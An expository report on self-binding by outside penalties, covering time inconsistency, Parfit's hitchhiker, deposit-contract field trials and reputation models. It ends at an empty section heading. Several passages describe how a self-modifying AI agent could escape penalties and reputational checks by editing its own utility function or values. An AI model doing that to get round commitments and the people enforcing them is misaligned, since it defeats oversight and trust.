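# Binding a Future Self by Outside Penalties: Whether It Works on an Agent That Can Change Itself, and Whether It Is Right

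## Why a later self may abandon an earlier plan

Precommitment, or self-binding, is the practice of restricting one's own later choices, or attaching a penalty to some of them, in order to keep to a plan. A smoker who hands a friend £200, and loses it if he smokes again, is precommitting through what economists call a deposit contract. A builder who signs a contract with damages for late completion is also precommitting. Writers on the subject often describe precommitment as an arrangement between an earlier self, who makes the plan, and a later self, who must carry it out.

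Two economists opened the modern discussion. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible spending plan will stick to it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a negotiator can make a threat or promise that the other side will believe. Both concluded that an agent can gain by having fewer or worse options later. They gave different reasons why the later self would otherwise abandon the plan, but neither reason covers the ordinary case in which the later self has learned something new.

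### Preferences that shift with the date

Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period of time. The person has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the things the person ranks higher. Strotz multiplied the utility of consumption at each date by a weight, given by the discount function, that depends on how far the date is from the present. The best plan is the one with the highest weighted total.

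The weights depend on how far off each outcome is, so they change as time passes. A person who repeats the calculation a month later may rank a different plan first and choose it, even though every expectation behind the old plan has proved correct. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose someone weights a reward by 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of days until it arrives, and can have either 50 units of utility on day 30 or 100 units on day 33. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/31, about 1.6, and the larger one 100/34, about 2.9, so the person plans to wait for the larger. On day 30 the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger only 100/4, or 25, so the person takes the smaller. The two rewards are worth the same when the smaller one is two days away (50/3 against 100/6), and after that the person prefers the smaller one, contrary to the earlier plan.

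Impatience alone does not make people abandon their plans. Someone who takes 10 per cent off a reward's weight for each day of delay will always value the larger reward at about 73 for every 50 of the smaller, whether on day 0 or day 30. Someone who halves the weight each day is just as consistent, and will always prefer the smaller reward. Strotz showed that in his model only discounting at a constant rate produces this consistency, because only then does the relative weight of two dates stay the same no matter when the person compares them. In his illustration, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision in 1956 as in 1957.

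Strotz doubted that people naturally value the future in a way that keeps their plans consistent. He supposed that most start out overvaluing whatever is close, and he pointed to the resolution that always starts next month and to the United States Army's custom of offering volunteers a furlough from the day they enlisted. Gul and Pesendorfer cite later experiments by Kirby and Herrnstein in which people chose the smaller, earlier reward when it was immediate and the larger, later one when both were delayed. But Gul and Pesendorfer do not think this evidence requires Strotz's explanation, and they built a model of self-control that aims to fit it with preferences that stay consistent over time. The reversal in behaviour is therefore better established than the claim that the person's preferences have changed.

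Strotz called a person who never notices the inconsistency, and so keeps breaking plans, a "spendthrift". Someone who does notice it can precommit, either irrevocably or, in Strotz's words, "by contriving a penalty for his future self". The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to give up the ideal plan and choose the best one that the later self will actually follow. He thought precommitment was better under certainty, and his examples included the Christmas savings clubs that people joined despite poor interest and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months. Later regret does not show that precommitment has failed, because the only reason to bind a later self is that it may want to get out.

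### New information

Strotz deliberately left risk out of his model, then brought it back to explain why people do not bind themselves far more often, a puzzle his own argument had created. He argued that people are unsure of both their future tastes and their future opportunities, so they will give something up to keep their options open.

Suppose someone resolves in January to run every morning and stakes money on it, then stops in March because a doctor finds a stress fracture. The runner still values health over sleep, but has learned that running no longer serves health. A rough test for telling this case from a shift in preferences is to ask whether the earlier self would still want the plan carried out if it knew everything the later self now knows. The January runner would drop the plan. The person in the discounting example would keep it, because on day 0 that person can already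 predict what the choice on day 30 will look like and still wants the larger reward.

The test is hard to apply because a runner who is tired of running can also give reasons for stopping, and may sincerely believe that a sore knee is the real one. Whoever holds the stake sees only that the runner has stopped, and a penalty that depends only on that will fall equally on a runner who is injured and one who is tired of running. It defends the earlier self's aims when the runner is tired of running, but works against them when the runner is injured.

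### Promises and threats after the fact

In Schelling's cases, someone can have reason to abandon a plan without any change in tastes or new knowledge. He set aside threats that only report what one would do anyway, such as a shopkeeper's warning that he will match a rival's price cut. He focused on threats to do something that would hurt both sides, such as ramming a car that does not give way or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Nobody has an incentive to carry out such a threat, before the event or after it, because all the benefit comes from the other party believing it. Schelling observed that once the threat has failed, both parties have an interest in undoing it, and the commitment is the only reason left to go ahead. A clever opponent foresees this and so does not believe the threat.

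Promises have the same defect, as the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated with an example now called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller's car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver for miles, a stranger, and offers a large reward for a ride home, payable on arrival because he has no money with him. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never knowingly does what will be worse for himself. Once he is safely home, paying would be a pure loss, so he would not pay. Because he knows this, the driver can tell that his promise is insincere and leaves him there.

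Deciding in the desert to pay up would save the traveller, but he cannot make that decision. A person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, and as long as he remains someone who never accepts a loss, he knows that he will not pay. To decide to pay, he would have to be someone who keeps promises even when doing so leaves him worse off, and such a person would have got the lift.

Both in the desert and at home, the traveller would most like to be home with his money, next to be home without it, and least to be left in the desert. Once he is home, he can no longer be left in the desert, so paying would gain him nothing. His two selves agree about which outcome is better, whereas in Strotz's case they disagree and a penalty lets one prevail over the other. The traveller loses because he has no way to commit himself in advance to paying.

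A court that enforces contracts would solve the traveller's problem. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and he can sign a contract under which failing to pay costs him $1,500. Paying is then cheaper once he gets home, and the driver knows this, so the driver doesn't have to rely on his honesty. Schelling made this point about companies, which have a legal right to sue and a "right" to be sued. Nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it without the second right, even though that right seems like a burden once a suit arrives.

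Where no court can enforce a promise, people may have to create a penalty themselves. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but has no way to bind himself to it. He could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, because he can expose the prisoner if the prisoner talks.

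A negotiator or a stranded traveller needs a penalty that the other party can see and believe in beforehand. Strotz's problem has no such requirement, because a saver who wants to control her own spending needs only a penalty that will influence her later self.

### Ways of binding

An agent that foresees its own deviation can do something about the later self's options, about their prices, or about the later self.

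The simplest way to hold a later self to a plan is to remove the option of abandoning it. Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and the sign on a lorry stating that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks. With the option gone, the later self cannot deviate, however much it wants to.

A penalty leaves an option available but makes it less attractive. Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller then holds out for $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him, so his refusal is sincere. The weakness, as Schelling pointed out, is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum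 to release the buyer from the bet. A pledged reputation can serve the same purpose as the $5,000, provided that people whose opinion matters will hear of the breach.

Changing the agent means making the later self want to do what the plan requires, or do it regardless of what it wants. Schelling remarked that truly vengeful people find it easiest to threaten ruinous revenge. Strotz thought that parents and social pressure teach children to discount the future at a constant rate when they plan, and that in some people this training replaces their original tastes. Some philosophers hold that an agent can keep to a plan with less change than this, through resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan because it adopted it.

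This report is about outside penalties, which are losses that other people or institutions impose on the later self if it deviates from the plan. Unlike a lock, a penalty leaves the decision with the later self, so it can deter that self only by threatening something it cares about. For example, a £200 fine does not deter someone who wouldn't mind losing £200.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

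That dependence is mostly harmless as long as the agent has little say in what its later self cares about. A self-modifying agent has more say, because it can change its own utility function, decision rule or code. Most of the formal work on the idea concerns artificial agents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes two models. In one, an action changes the agent's future policy, the rule by which it selects what to do, but not its utility function. In the other, an action changes the future utility function, and the policy changes as a result. Both models assume that the agent can make any such change at any moment. The paper describes this as an overestimate, although a physical agent with versatile enough means of acting can usually find some way to damage its own internals or reprogram its source code. *Model-based Utility Functions*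 (2011) describes a version from earlier work in which the agent can alter its program but not the hardware that runs it.

Utility functions may describe agents that can change themselves better than they describe people. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. People can change themselves only slowly and partially, for example by forming habits or learning not to care what other people think.

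An agent's ability to rewrite itself could undo an outside penalty. An agent that wants to be free of its plan might first edit its utility function so that losing money or trust no longer matters to it, and then deviate. Or it might change so much that the people who hold its deposit, or remember its record, could no longer tell whether it was the agent they had dealt with. But the earlier self could also write the plan into its own values and so need no penalty. And an edit is itself an action, which the agent has to choose by some ranking of outcomes, presumably the one it has at the time. We therefore can't tell from the definition alone whether the ability to rewrite oneself makes outside penalties useless, unnecessary or neither.

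*How can humans make precommitments?*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, is about how to prevent one's future self from reasoning its way out of a commitment. The opening post uses the example of nuclear deterrence. Once deterrence has failed, shooting back will only kill more civilians, so it is unclear why anyone would do it. Some replies propose changing the agent, by drawing on pride, honour and guilt, by training oneself into the habit of keeping one's word, or by altering one's utility function to include a concern for one's commitments. Others rely on outside arrangements. One recommends a lawyer, a notary and a signed contract, and distrust of any precommitment for which these are not a realistic option.

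Another commenter thinks the most obvious solution is to coerce one's future self by making it worse to break the plan than to follow it. The commenter adds that this is in principle no different from coercing someone else, and that one could ask whether it is any more ethical. Strotz came close to the same thought when he wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and he considered the ethical issues basically unanswered, if not unanswerable. If the comparison holds, it raises the usual questions of whether the threatened loss will change the behavior of the person who faces it, and what gives anyone the right to threaten it.

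## How an outside penalty holds the later self to the plan

An outside penalty works if the later self expects to lose more by deviating than it would gain. Let g be the gain from deviating, meaning how much better off the later self would be, by its own ranking, if it dropped the plan. Let L be the loss it suffers under the penalty, and p the chance that someone detects a breach and imposes that loss. A later self that deviates gains g and expects to lose p times L, so it keeps the plan as long as

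g ≤ pL.

Suppose g is 40 and L is 60. If the later self puts the chance of punishment at 0.8, the expected penalty is 48, which is more than the gain, so it keeps the plan. If it puts the chance at 0.6, the expected penalty is 36, so it breaks the plan. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance is two in three. The contract that would have rescued Parfit's hitchhiker has the same proportions, with a gain of $1,000 and a penalty of $1,500. If he just compares the sums, he pays only if he thinks the driver would win at least two times in three.

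All three quantities depend on what the later self believes and values. A camera deters people only if they suspect it is there, and a dummy camera can deter them very well. Losing a £200 stake matters less to someone who has come into money since making it. And g includes any craving or fatigue the later self feels at the time, which the earlier self has to estimate without feeling it.

A penalty that works is never imposed, so the agent loses nothing. A penalty that is slightly too weak is worse than none. With p = 0.6 and L = 60, the earlier self sees its plan abandoned and can also expect to lose 36. Raising L to 70 would bring the expected penalty to 42 and save the plan. But a larger penalty also puts more at risk, because people sometimes fail for reasons they cannot help, such as illness or a lost job, and then they lose whatever they staked.

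Wrongful punishment also weakens a penalty. If an agent that keeps the plan has a chance q of being punished by mistake, deviating adds only p − q to its risk of punishment, and the condition becomes g ≤ (p − q)L. With p at 0.8, a judge who wrongly punishes one faithful agent in five reduces the effective penalty from 48 to 36. The later self then breaks the plan, as it would if the judge missed 40 per cent of breaches and never punished a faithful agent.

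### Setting the penalty too low

A penalty also deters less if it arrives late. In *Commitment*, a chapter of online notes on behavioural economics, Collins gives the example of a smoker who gives everything in the future half weight. Smoking this month is worth 5 to him. Better health next month is worth 8, which feels like 4 now, so he smokes. If he has staked 5 units, payable next month, the loss feels like 2.5 now. That reduces the value of smoking to 2.5, which is less than 4, so he abstains. Without a stake, he gains 1 by smoking, so any stake above 2 would be enough if payable next month, and any stake above 1 if payable immediately.

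Collins concludes that in problems of this form, the agent can commit to any action by setting a high enough stake. This is true if the agent predicts its own behavior perfectly and never fails by accident. John (2016), in *When Commitment Fails*, dropped both assumptions in a model of someone saving for a single large purchase.

In an illustration of her model, a woman earns 100 a month and wants something that costs 180 and is worth 220 to her, so she has to save 80 this month. Each month there is a one-in-ten chance that she loses her income. If she keeps her income next month, she gets something worth 220 instead of spending 100, a gain of 120. If she loses it, she can still spend the 80. The average benefit of saving is 116, but she gives the future half weight, so it feels like 58. Saving 80 therefore leaves her 22 worse off by her own reckoning at the time. That 22 is her gain from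 deviating, and a penalty of that size, if it were certain, would make her save.

Now suppose that when she chooses the penalty, she believes she will give the future a weight of 0.6. The benefit of saving would then feel like about 70, so she expects to gain about 10 by not saving and sets the penalty at 11. When the month comes, her gain from not saving is 22, so she spends the money and pays the penalty.

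In John's model this happens to everyone who binds herself while overestimating her own patience, even slightly. The best penalty is the smallest one that works, because a larger one gives no extra control and costs more if her income fails. Someone who overestimates her patience will aim for that minimum and set the penalty too low. The error can also keep her from binding herself at all. If the woman in the example believed her weight was 0.7, she would expect to save without a penalty.

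John's result depends on the choice being all or nothing. It also leaves out people who know they might be wrong and add a margin for safety. John does discuss this possibility, and expects it would lead to few contracts, high penalties and few defaults.

### Stakes, judges and collectors

In a deposit contract the agent hands over the money in advance, so nobody has to pursue it for payment, but it cannot lose more than it has paid in. John encountered this limit when she tested a savings account whose clients chose their own penalty. They could choose any sum above a minimum, but the bank could be sure of collecting only the minimum, because it required an opening deposit at least that large. A client who chose a higher penalty and then stopped saving might escape part of it.

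With a legal claim, by contrast, the agent hands over nothing in advance and can put at risk far more than it has in cash, but somebody must then sue, win and collect, and doubt about any of these lowers p. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), writing about how self-interested agents might bind themselves to cooperate, mention smart contracts as an alternative. These are computer programs that execute when preset conditions hold, and people use them in cryptocurrencies to enforce terms without a third party. They suit financial terms better than a promise to give up smoking, because code can check whether a payment was made more easily than whether someone has smoked.

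The economist Oliver Williamson, in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*, compared some business arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages. A hostage in his sense is something valuable that one party puts at risk to support a deal. The prospect of losing it deters the giver from breaching the deal, but a holder who would like to keep it has a reason to invent a breach. In Williamson's example, a king who cherishes two daughters equally should therefore send the plainer one. By the same logic, a family photograph album makes a better hostage than a gold watch if the owner would miss it as much.

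Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. On stickK, a website for commitment contracts, the user states a goal and a deadline and puts up a stake. According to Collins, either the user or a referee the user appointed reports the result at the deadline, and not reporting counts as failure. A user willing to lie in his own report faces a p close to zero. Appointing a referee raises p, unless the referee is a friend who doesn't want him to lose the money.

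Even an honest judge may be able to check only part of the plan. A urine test for nicotine shows whether someone has smoked in the last few days, but the plan was to quit for good.

L depends on where the money goes. Losing £200 to a charity one admires hurts less than losing it to a cause one detests, so stickK lets users name an "anti-charity". Collins used the site while writing his doctoral thesis, agreeing to forfeit sums such as $500 to the National Rifle Association if he missed a deadline, and missed only one. If the judge keeps the money, the agent has to worry that the judge will falsely find a breach. In John's trial the bank gave the penalties to charity, because many people in the area distrusted banks and a penalty the bank kept would have looked less like a tool for binding oneself.

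### Buying a release

Whoever can enforce a penalty can usually also agree to cancel it, so the later self can try to buy a release from the penalty, as the seller could in Schelling's house-buying example.

When g is 40 and the expected penalty is 48, the penalty works if nobody interferes. The later self keeps the plan, and the holder of the penalty receives nothing. But the later self would pay up to 40 for a release, because it could then deviate and gain 40. A holder with no stake in the plan gains from any payment. If the holder sells a release for 20, each of them is 20 better off, and the later self abandons the earlier self's plan.

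A larger penalty would not prevent this. Whether L is 60 or 6,000, the later self will pay up to 40 to be released, because its alternative is to keep the plan and pay nothing. The earlier self has set up a price that the two parties will negotiate later and that will always be below 40, though it may believe it has set up a penalty of 60.

If the holder would lose 50 from the deviation, it would want at least 50 for a release. The later self would offer at most 40, so they could not agree. A holder who would lose only 30 would accept something between 30 and 40. So the plan is safe from this kind of bargain only if its holder would lose at least as much from the deviation as the later self would gain.

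The person who receives a promise is usually well placed to hold the promiser to it. If Parfit's driver released the traveller from paying the promised $1,000, the driver would lose exactly what the traveller saved, so no price for the release would leave both better off. A resolution to diet or save has no such person to enforce it. The smoker who hands £200 to a friend is relying on someone who wants him to be healthy but would dislike taking his money, and who may let him off for nothing out of sympathy for his later self. A charity that stands to receive the deposit is no safer, because it gets nothing if the smoker succeeds and so it too would gain by selling him a release.

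One remedy is to put someone in charge of the penalty who has other reasons to refuse to cancel it. A firm that sells commitment contracts, for example, would lose its customers if they found out that it often cancels contracts. Another remedy is to require many people to agree before anyone can cancel the penalty. A deadline can also arrive before anyone has time to negotiate. The most direct method is to give nobody the power to cancel, as when a smart contract transfers the money automatically. But if nobody can cancel the penalty, the runner with the stress fracture must pay it too.

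Some discretion can be worth keeping for this reason. In a smoking trial in the Philippines, one client's test strip turned blue, a colour not on the scale of results. The likely cause was a medicine for tuberculosis, and the bank returned his deposit. The bank also allowed people up to three more weeks to take the test if they had a good reason for missing it. An escape clause, which sets out such exceptions in advance, leaves less to the holder's judgement.

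### A deposit against smoking

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports the trial with the blue strip, one of the best tests of a deposit contract. The researchers worked with a bank on the island of Mindanao, whose staff approached people in the street and enrolled 2,000 smokers. The smokers were randomly assigned to receive the offer of a deposit contract, pocket-sized pictures of the damage that smoking does, or neither. All received a leaflet and tips on quitting.

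A smoker who signed the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about $1. For most clients, a bank employee came by every week to collect further deposits, and the bank suggested depositing the money they would have spent on cigarettes. The account earned no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months, a bank technician tested the client's urine for nicotine and its by-products. Clients who passed got all their money back. If a client failed or missed the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

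Of the 781 people who received the offer, 83 (11 per cent) signed. Six months later, 29 of them passed and 54 failed. Those who failed forfeited an average of 277 pesos, about $5.50. The penalty was not enough for about two-thirds of the people who bound themselves.

Giné and colleagues put more weight on a second test at twelve months, which came with only a day or two's notice and with no deposit at stake. People who had received the offer, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was roughly 9 to 15 per cent. The exact figures depend on the statistical controls and on how one counts those who did not take the test. The pictures had no detectable effect. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to stickK, Karlan as its president and Zinman as an adviser.

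The penalty probably doesn't account for all of this improvement. An effect of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people amounts to about 27 extra passes, but only 21 of the 83 signers passed at twelve months, and some of them would presumably have quit anyway. Either the offer helped some people who turned it down, or the estimate is too high, which is quite possible because its margin of error extends almost to zero. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that hearing about the contract may itself have changed behaviour, for instance by making quitting seem more feasible.

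By the second test the penalty had expired, because the bank had returned or given away every deposit. Of the 29 people who had passed at six months, 14 passed again. One woman who worked in a bar told interviewers that fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse the cigarettes that customers and colleagues kept offering. She stopped smoking for about a year, then went back to around 20 a day. Two other former clients were still not smoking three years later, but both thought they would have quit eventually without the contract, so the penalty may have led them to quit sooner.

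The client's later self also partly chose the size of the penalty, L in the condition. Nine in ten clients opened their account with the minimum, and the stake grew only if they kept making deposits. Those who would later pass built up an average of 1,080 pesos, while only about one in ten of those who would fail were still making deposits by the halfway point. The stake was therefore smallest for the people who turned out to need the most help. Giné and colleagues see a merit in this, since it limited what those people lost, and they warn that the pattern does not show that larger deposits cause success.

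The weekly visits may have mattered as much as the money. About 12 per cent of people signed when the offer included a collector from the bank, against about 4 per cent when they had to take their deposits to a branch. A visit saves a trip, but the collector may also notice the smell of smoke, which is a small social penalty. The trial cannot separate the effect of this social penalty from that of the deposit.

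### Locked savings and self-chosen penalties

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested restricting people's access to their own savings instead of penalising them. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank and offered a restricted account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in the control group.

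Many account holders failed to save as planned despite that average, since a lock can stop people from withdrawing money but cannot make them deposit it. John (2018), in the later version of *When Commitment Fails*, points out that half of those who opened the account never made another deposit. Of the 62 who chose to lock their money until they reached a target sum, only six reached it within a year.

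The account in John's own study was meant to make clients put money in. Her team surveyed 913 people who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. They lived in low-income areas near two branches of another bank, on Mindanao and the neighbouring island of Camiguin. Marketers helped them draw up savings plans and gave them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. Half of the sample could also choose to make the plan binding. Those who did agreed to pay in a fixed sum every week or two and chose a penalty. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest of the money.

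Twenty-seven per cent of the people offered this account accepted. By the date they needed the money, about 130 days later on average, the people offered it had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved 27. Another group was offered an account that worked like the lock in the earlier trial. More of them accepted, 42 per cent, but the average gain was only 148 pesos. On average, offering a penalty for failing to save raised savings nearly three times as much as offering a ban on withdrawals.

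Of the clients who had bound themselves to instalments, 55 per cent defaulted and paid penalties of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. About 80 per cent of all clients had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed. For someone with the median savings goal of 2,400 pesos, the penalty for abandoning the entire plan was then 150 pesos, the same as the median weekly instalment.

John thinks the penalties were probably too weak, as her model predicts for people who overestimate their self-control. Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. If bad luck were the main cause, more would probably have failed partway through. She also had a rough measure of whether people were both inconsistent and aware of it, which combined their answers about choices over time with how tempted they said they felt. People who scored high were less likely to open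 the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. This fits her explanation, but the measure is indirect. In the earlier version of the paper, she also found some support for two other causes, over-optimism about income and conflict within the household.

Her comparison of other studies suggests such failures are common. Only 20 per cent of people who had bet money on losing weight won their bets, and in many settings well under half of people follow through. But missing a target does not prove harm, since several clients in the smoking trial who failed the test said they had cut down on cigarettes.

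*Do You Know Your Future Self?* (Branch and Mosenkis, 2022) describes the exception, a study of workers in India. Each worker could choose a daily output target and would receive only half the usual rate per unit if he missed it. Workers met their targets 97 per cent of the time. Branch and Mosenkis think the workers were using the contract to keep themselves from going home early, not to produce more than before. The researchers had set a large loss, and the workers had chosen targets that left only a small gain from giving up. Both make the condition g ≤ pL easier to meet, so the result does not show that penalties can hold people to ambitious plans.

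### Who signs, and why so few do

If people sign commitment contracts because they understand their own weakness, the signers should be those who are inconsistent and know it. There was a hint of this in the smoking trial, where people who said they avoided places that made them want to smoke were more likely to sign, although the link weakened once the analysis accounted for other characteristics.

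A larger experiment points the other way. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) offered 1,248 people contracts to encourage gym attendance. The contracts carried penalties and no financial upside, so a person who trusted herself to go had no reason to sign one. But *Who Chooses Commitment?* reports little association between signing and either actual or perceived inconsistency. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that signing is a sign of self-knowledge. It fits better with John's account, in which people who see the problem more clearly realise that a weak penalty will not hold them.

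The same researchers estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off overall. A plain subsidy for each gym visit would have produced the same average change in attendance more efficiently. Their estimate depends on one model of how people discount the future, so it is less certain than the finding about who signed.

In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) tried to explain why people so rarely bind themselves. Experimenters can persuade a minority to do it, but very little commitment appears in the market unless behavioural economists or their students are involved. Even stickK was founded by two economists and a business student they recruited.

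He models someone with a single chore, such as enrolling in a pension scheme. The chore takes an hour, and the cost of that hour varies from day to day between nothing and $40. She learns each day's cost only when the day comes. Every day of delay costs her another $5, and she gives future costs 70 per cent of the weight of present ones. Beforehand, she can either commit to doing the chore on the first day or leave herself free to choose the day.

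If she commits to the first day, the chore costs her $20 on average. By Laibson's equations, if she doesn't commit, she will wait for a day when it costs less than about $14.70, and the chore and the delay together will cost about $16. Ideally, she would do the chore on any day when it costs less than $20, which would bring the total down to $15. Procrastinating therefore costs her about $1, and committing would cost her about $4 more than procrastinating. She is right not to bind herself, even though she knows exactly how she will behave.

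Commitment can be worthwhile if delay costs more. At $20 a day, leaving herself free would cost about $22, while committing would cost $20. But that $2 saving is less than the $5 worth of trouble and fees that Laibson supposes a contract might take to arrange. Overconfidence reduces the demand for commitment further. If she expects to give the future a weight of 0.85 when the true figure is 0.7, she will want even a free commitment only when delay costs between about $15 and $27 a day, rather than the range of about $11 to $37 if she knew the true weight.

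Laibson's figures are for a one-off chore, and a smoker who fails to quit stands to lose far more than a dollar. His argument also concerns a binding deadline, which people cannot pay to miss. But the drawbacks he identifies apply to penalties too. In John's model, people who know they are very inconsistent may refuse to sign because only a large penalty would hold them, and they would have to pay it if they lost their income. Fewer smokers signed up when they had to carry their deposits to a branch, which fits Laibson's view that a little inconvenience can outweigh the benefit people see in binding themselves. He expects that free or nearly free commitments may attract more people.

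The people in these trials had only a few ways to weaken a penalty. A smoker could stop adding to the account, but he could not decide to stop caring about the pesos already in it. An agent that can edit its own values might be able to do that, and caring somewhat less would be enough. In the running example, with the chance of punishment at 0.8, it would only need to reduce the loss it feels from 60 to below 50, because the expected penalty would then be less than 40. We can't infer from the behaviour of smokers and savers whether such an agent would want to make that edit, since none of them had the option.

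## Loss of reputation as the penalty

A deposit contract needs somebody to hold the money, decide whether the agent has failed and keep the money if it has. Loss of reputation needs no such enforcer, because people who hear that an agent broke its word have their own reasons to lend to it less, hire it less or stop believing it. The penalty is hard to cancel because the later self cannot strike a deal with everyone who might have trusted it. But the earlier self cannot set the size of the penalty, which depends on how much the later self gains from other people's trust, what those people notice and how long they remember it.

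### What a good name is worth

Suppose that an agent people trust gains v more in each period than one they do not trust. Suppose also that it discounts at a constant rate, giving the next period a weight of d, the one after that d², and so on. If it breaks its word today and nobody ever trusts it again, it loses

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

With v = 10 and d = 0.9, the loss is 90, which takes the place of L in the condition g ≤ pL. A later self that would gain 40 by deviating therefore keeps to its plan if every breach is discovered, and it still does so if the chance of discovery is at least 4/9.

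Forgiveness makes the loss much smaller. If trust returns after three periods, the agent loses 9 + 8.1 + 7.3, or about 24, so it gains by breaking its word for 40. Five periods of distrust would cause a loss of about 37 and six about 42, so distrust must last at least six periods to deter it. Slow news also weakens the penalty. If people learn of the breach eight periods late, even permanent distrust amounts to a loss of less than 39 on the day the agent decides, which is too little to deter it.

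The weight d also has to account for the chance that the agent's dealings will end. An agent that gives the next period a weight of 0.95, but sees a one-in-ten chance that there won't be one, should set d to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Its reputation is then worth about 59.

An impatient later self gives less weight to a reputational loss because it lies in the future, as with the smoker's stake payable next month. If the later self further multiplies everything in the future by one half, the loss of 90 counts as 45, which just outweighs the gain of 40 from deviating. If it multiplies by 0.4, the loss counts as 36, and the later self deviates. The earlier self cannot fix this by making the penalty come sooner, as it could with a deposit.

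The calculation also assumes that people will stay away. If trust benefits both sides, both lose when it ends, so a partner who has been let down has a reason to accept an apology. Schelling's threats had the same weakness once they had failed. In a repeated game, distrust can sustain itself. If nobody will trust the agent whatever it does, it gains nothing by keeping its word, so people are right not to trust it. But forgiveness can sustain itself too, and the theory of repeated games does not determine which of the two people will expect. People have a stronger reason to stay away if they have learned something about the agent from the breach.

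### Imitating an agent that always keeps its word

Two 1982 articles built a theory of reputation on this idea: *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both dealt with an established firm, such as a chain of shops, that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town would, but it might frighten off competitors elsewhere. If everyone knows the chain's costs and the number of towns, the threat of a price war fails. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain would share. Its conduct in the second-last town therefore cannot affect the last, so it would share the second-last town too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

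This changes if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain's owner would fight at any cost. An ordinary owner can then gain by fighting early on, which keeps competitors unsure which kind of owner they face.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose an agent deals with a series of partners, each of whom knows everything it did before. A partner who trusts the agent gains 1 if it keeps its word and loses 1 if it doesn't, so a partner trusts it only if it is at least 50% likely to keep its word. The agent gets 10 by keeping its word to a partner who trusts it, 50 by breaking it, and nothing if the partner stays away. It values a gain in the next dealing at 0.9 times the same gain now. The partners think the agent might be steadfast, meaning that it always keeps its word, but it is in fact an ordinary agent that cares only about its own gains.

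An ordinary agent will break its word with the last partner, so that partner trusts an agent only if there is at least an even chance that it is steadfast. If an ordinary agent breaks its word with the second-last partner, it gets 50 and is exposed as ordinary. If it keeps its word, it gets 10 now and, if the last partner then trusts it, 50 later, which is worth 45 today. That total of 55 is more than 50, so an ordinary agent wants to look steadfast for one more round.

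An ordinary agent cannot imitate a steadfast one every time, because the last partner would then learn nothing from its good record. Suppose the initial chance that the agent is steadfast is one in four. In equilibrium, an ordinary agent keeps its word to the second-last partner one time in three. Across both types, the chance that the agent keeps its word to that partner is therefore even, and the partner is willing to trust it. If the agent does keep its word, the last partner sees an even chance that it is steadfast and trusts it eight times in nine, often enough to make the imitation worthwhile.

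Each extra partner halves the initial chance that this requires. With three partners it is one in eight, and with ten it is one in 1,024. With twenty partners and an initial chance of one in 1,000, an ordinary agent is certain to keep its word in the first ten dealings and may break it only after that.

Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, starts from a more general result that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1989 and 1992. If buyers believe there is even a small chance that a seller will always supply high quality, a patient seller can secure high returns from a reputation for quality, and the buyers' mistrust cannot last.

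In these models, no steadfast agent needs to exist, as long as partners can't rule out that they are dealing with one. A single breach may destroy an agent's reputation, because a steadfast agent never breaks its word and so the breach proves that this agent is ordinary. An apology doesn't change that. The agent would have to show that it had since become a different kind of agent, as one that can rewrite its own values might try to do.

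### When there is no future left to lose

Even after keeping nineteen promises, the ordinary agent in the example cheats the twentieth partner if that partner trusts it. Fear of losing a reputation does not restrain someone who is about to retire, or a firm that its owners are about to close. If the partners had been sure from the start that the agent was ordinary, and had known which dealing would be the last, none of them would have trusted it. A deposit avoids this problem because the holder can keep it until after the last dealing.

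An end at an unknown date does less damage than a known one, because it only lowers d. But a single unusually large temptation can do as much damage as a known end. If an agent's reputation is worth 90 to it, the agent will keep a promise every time breaking it would gain 40, but will break it the first time it could gain 100.

Parfit's hitchhiker will probably never meet the driver again, so he loses nothing by breaking his promise unless the driver can tell people whose trust he will need.

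### Breaches that are hard to see

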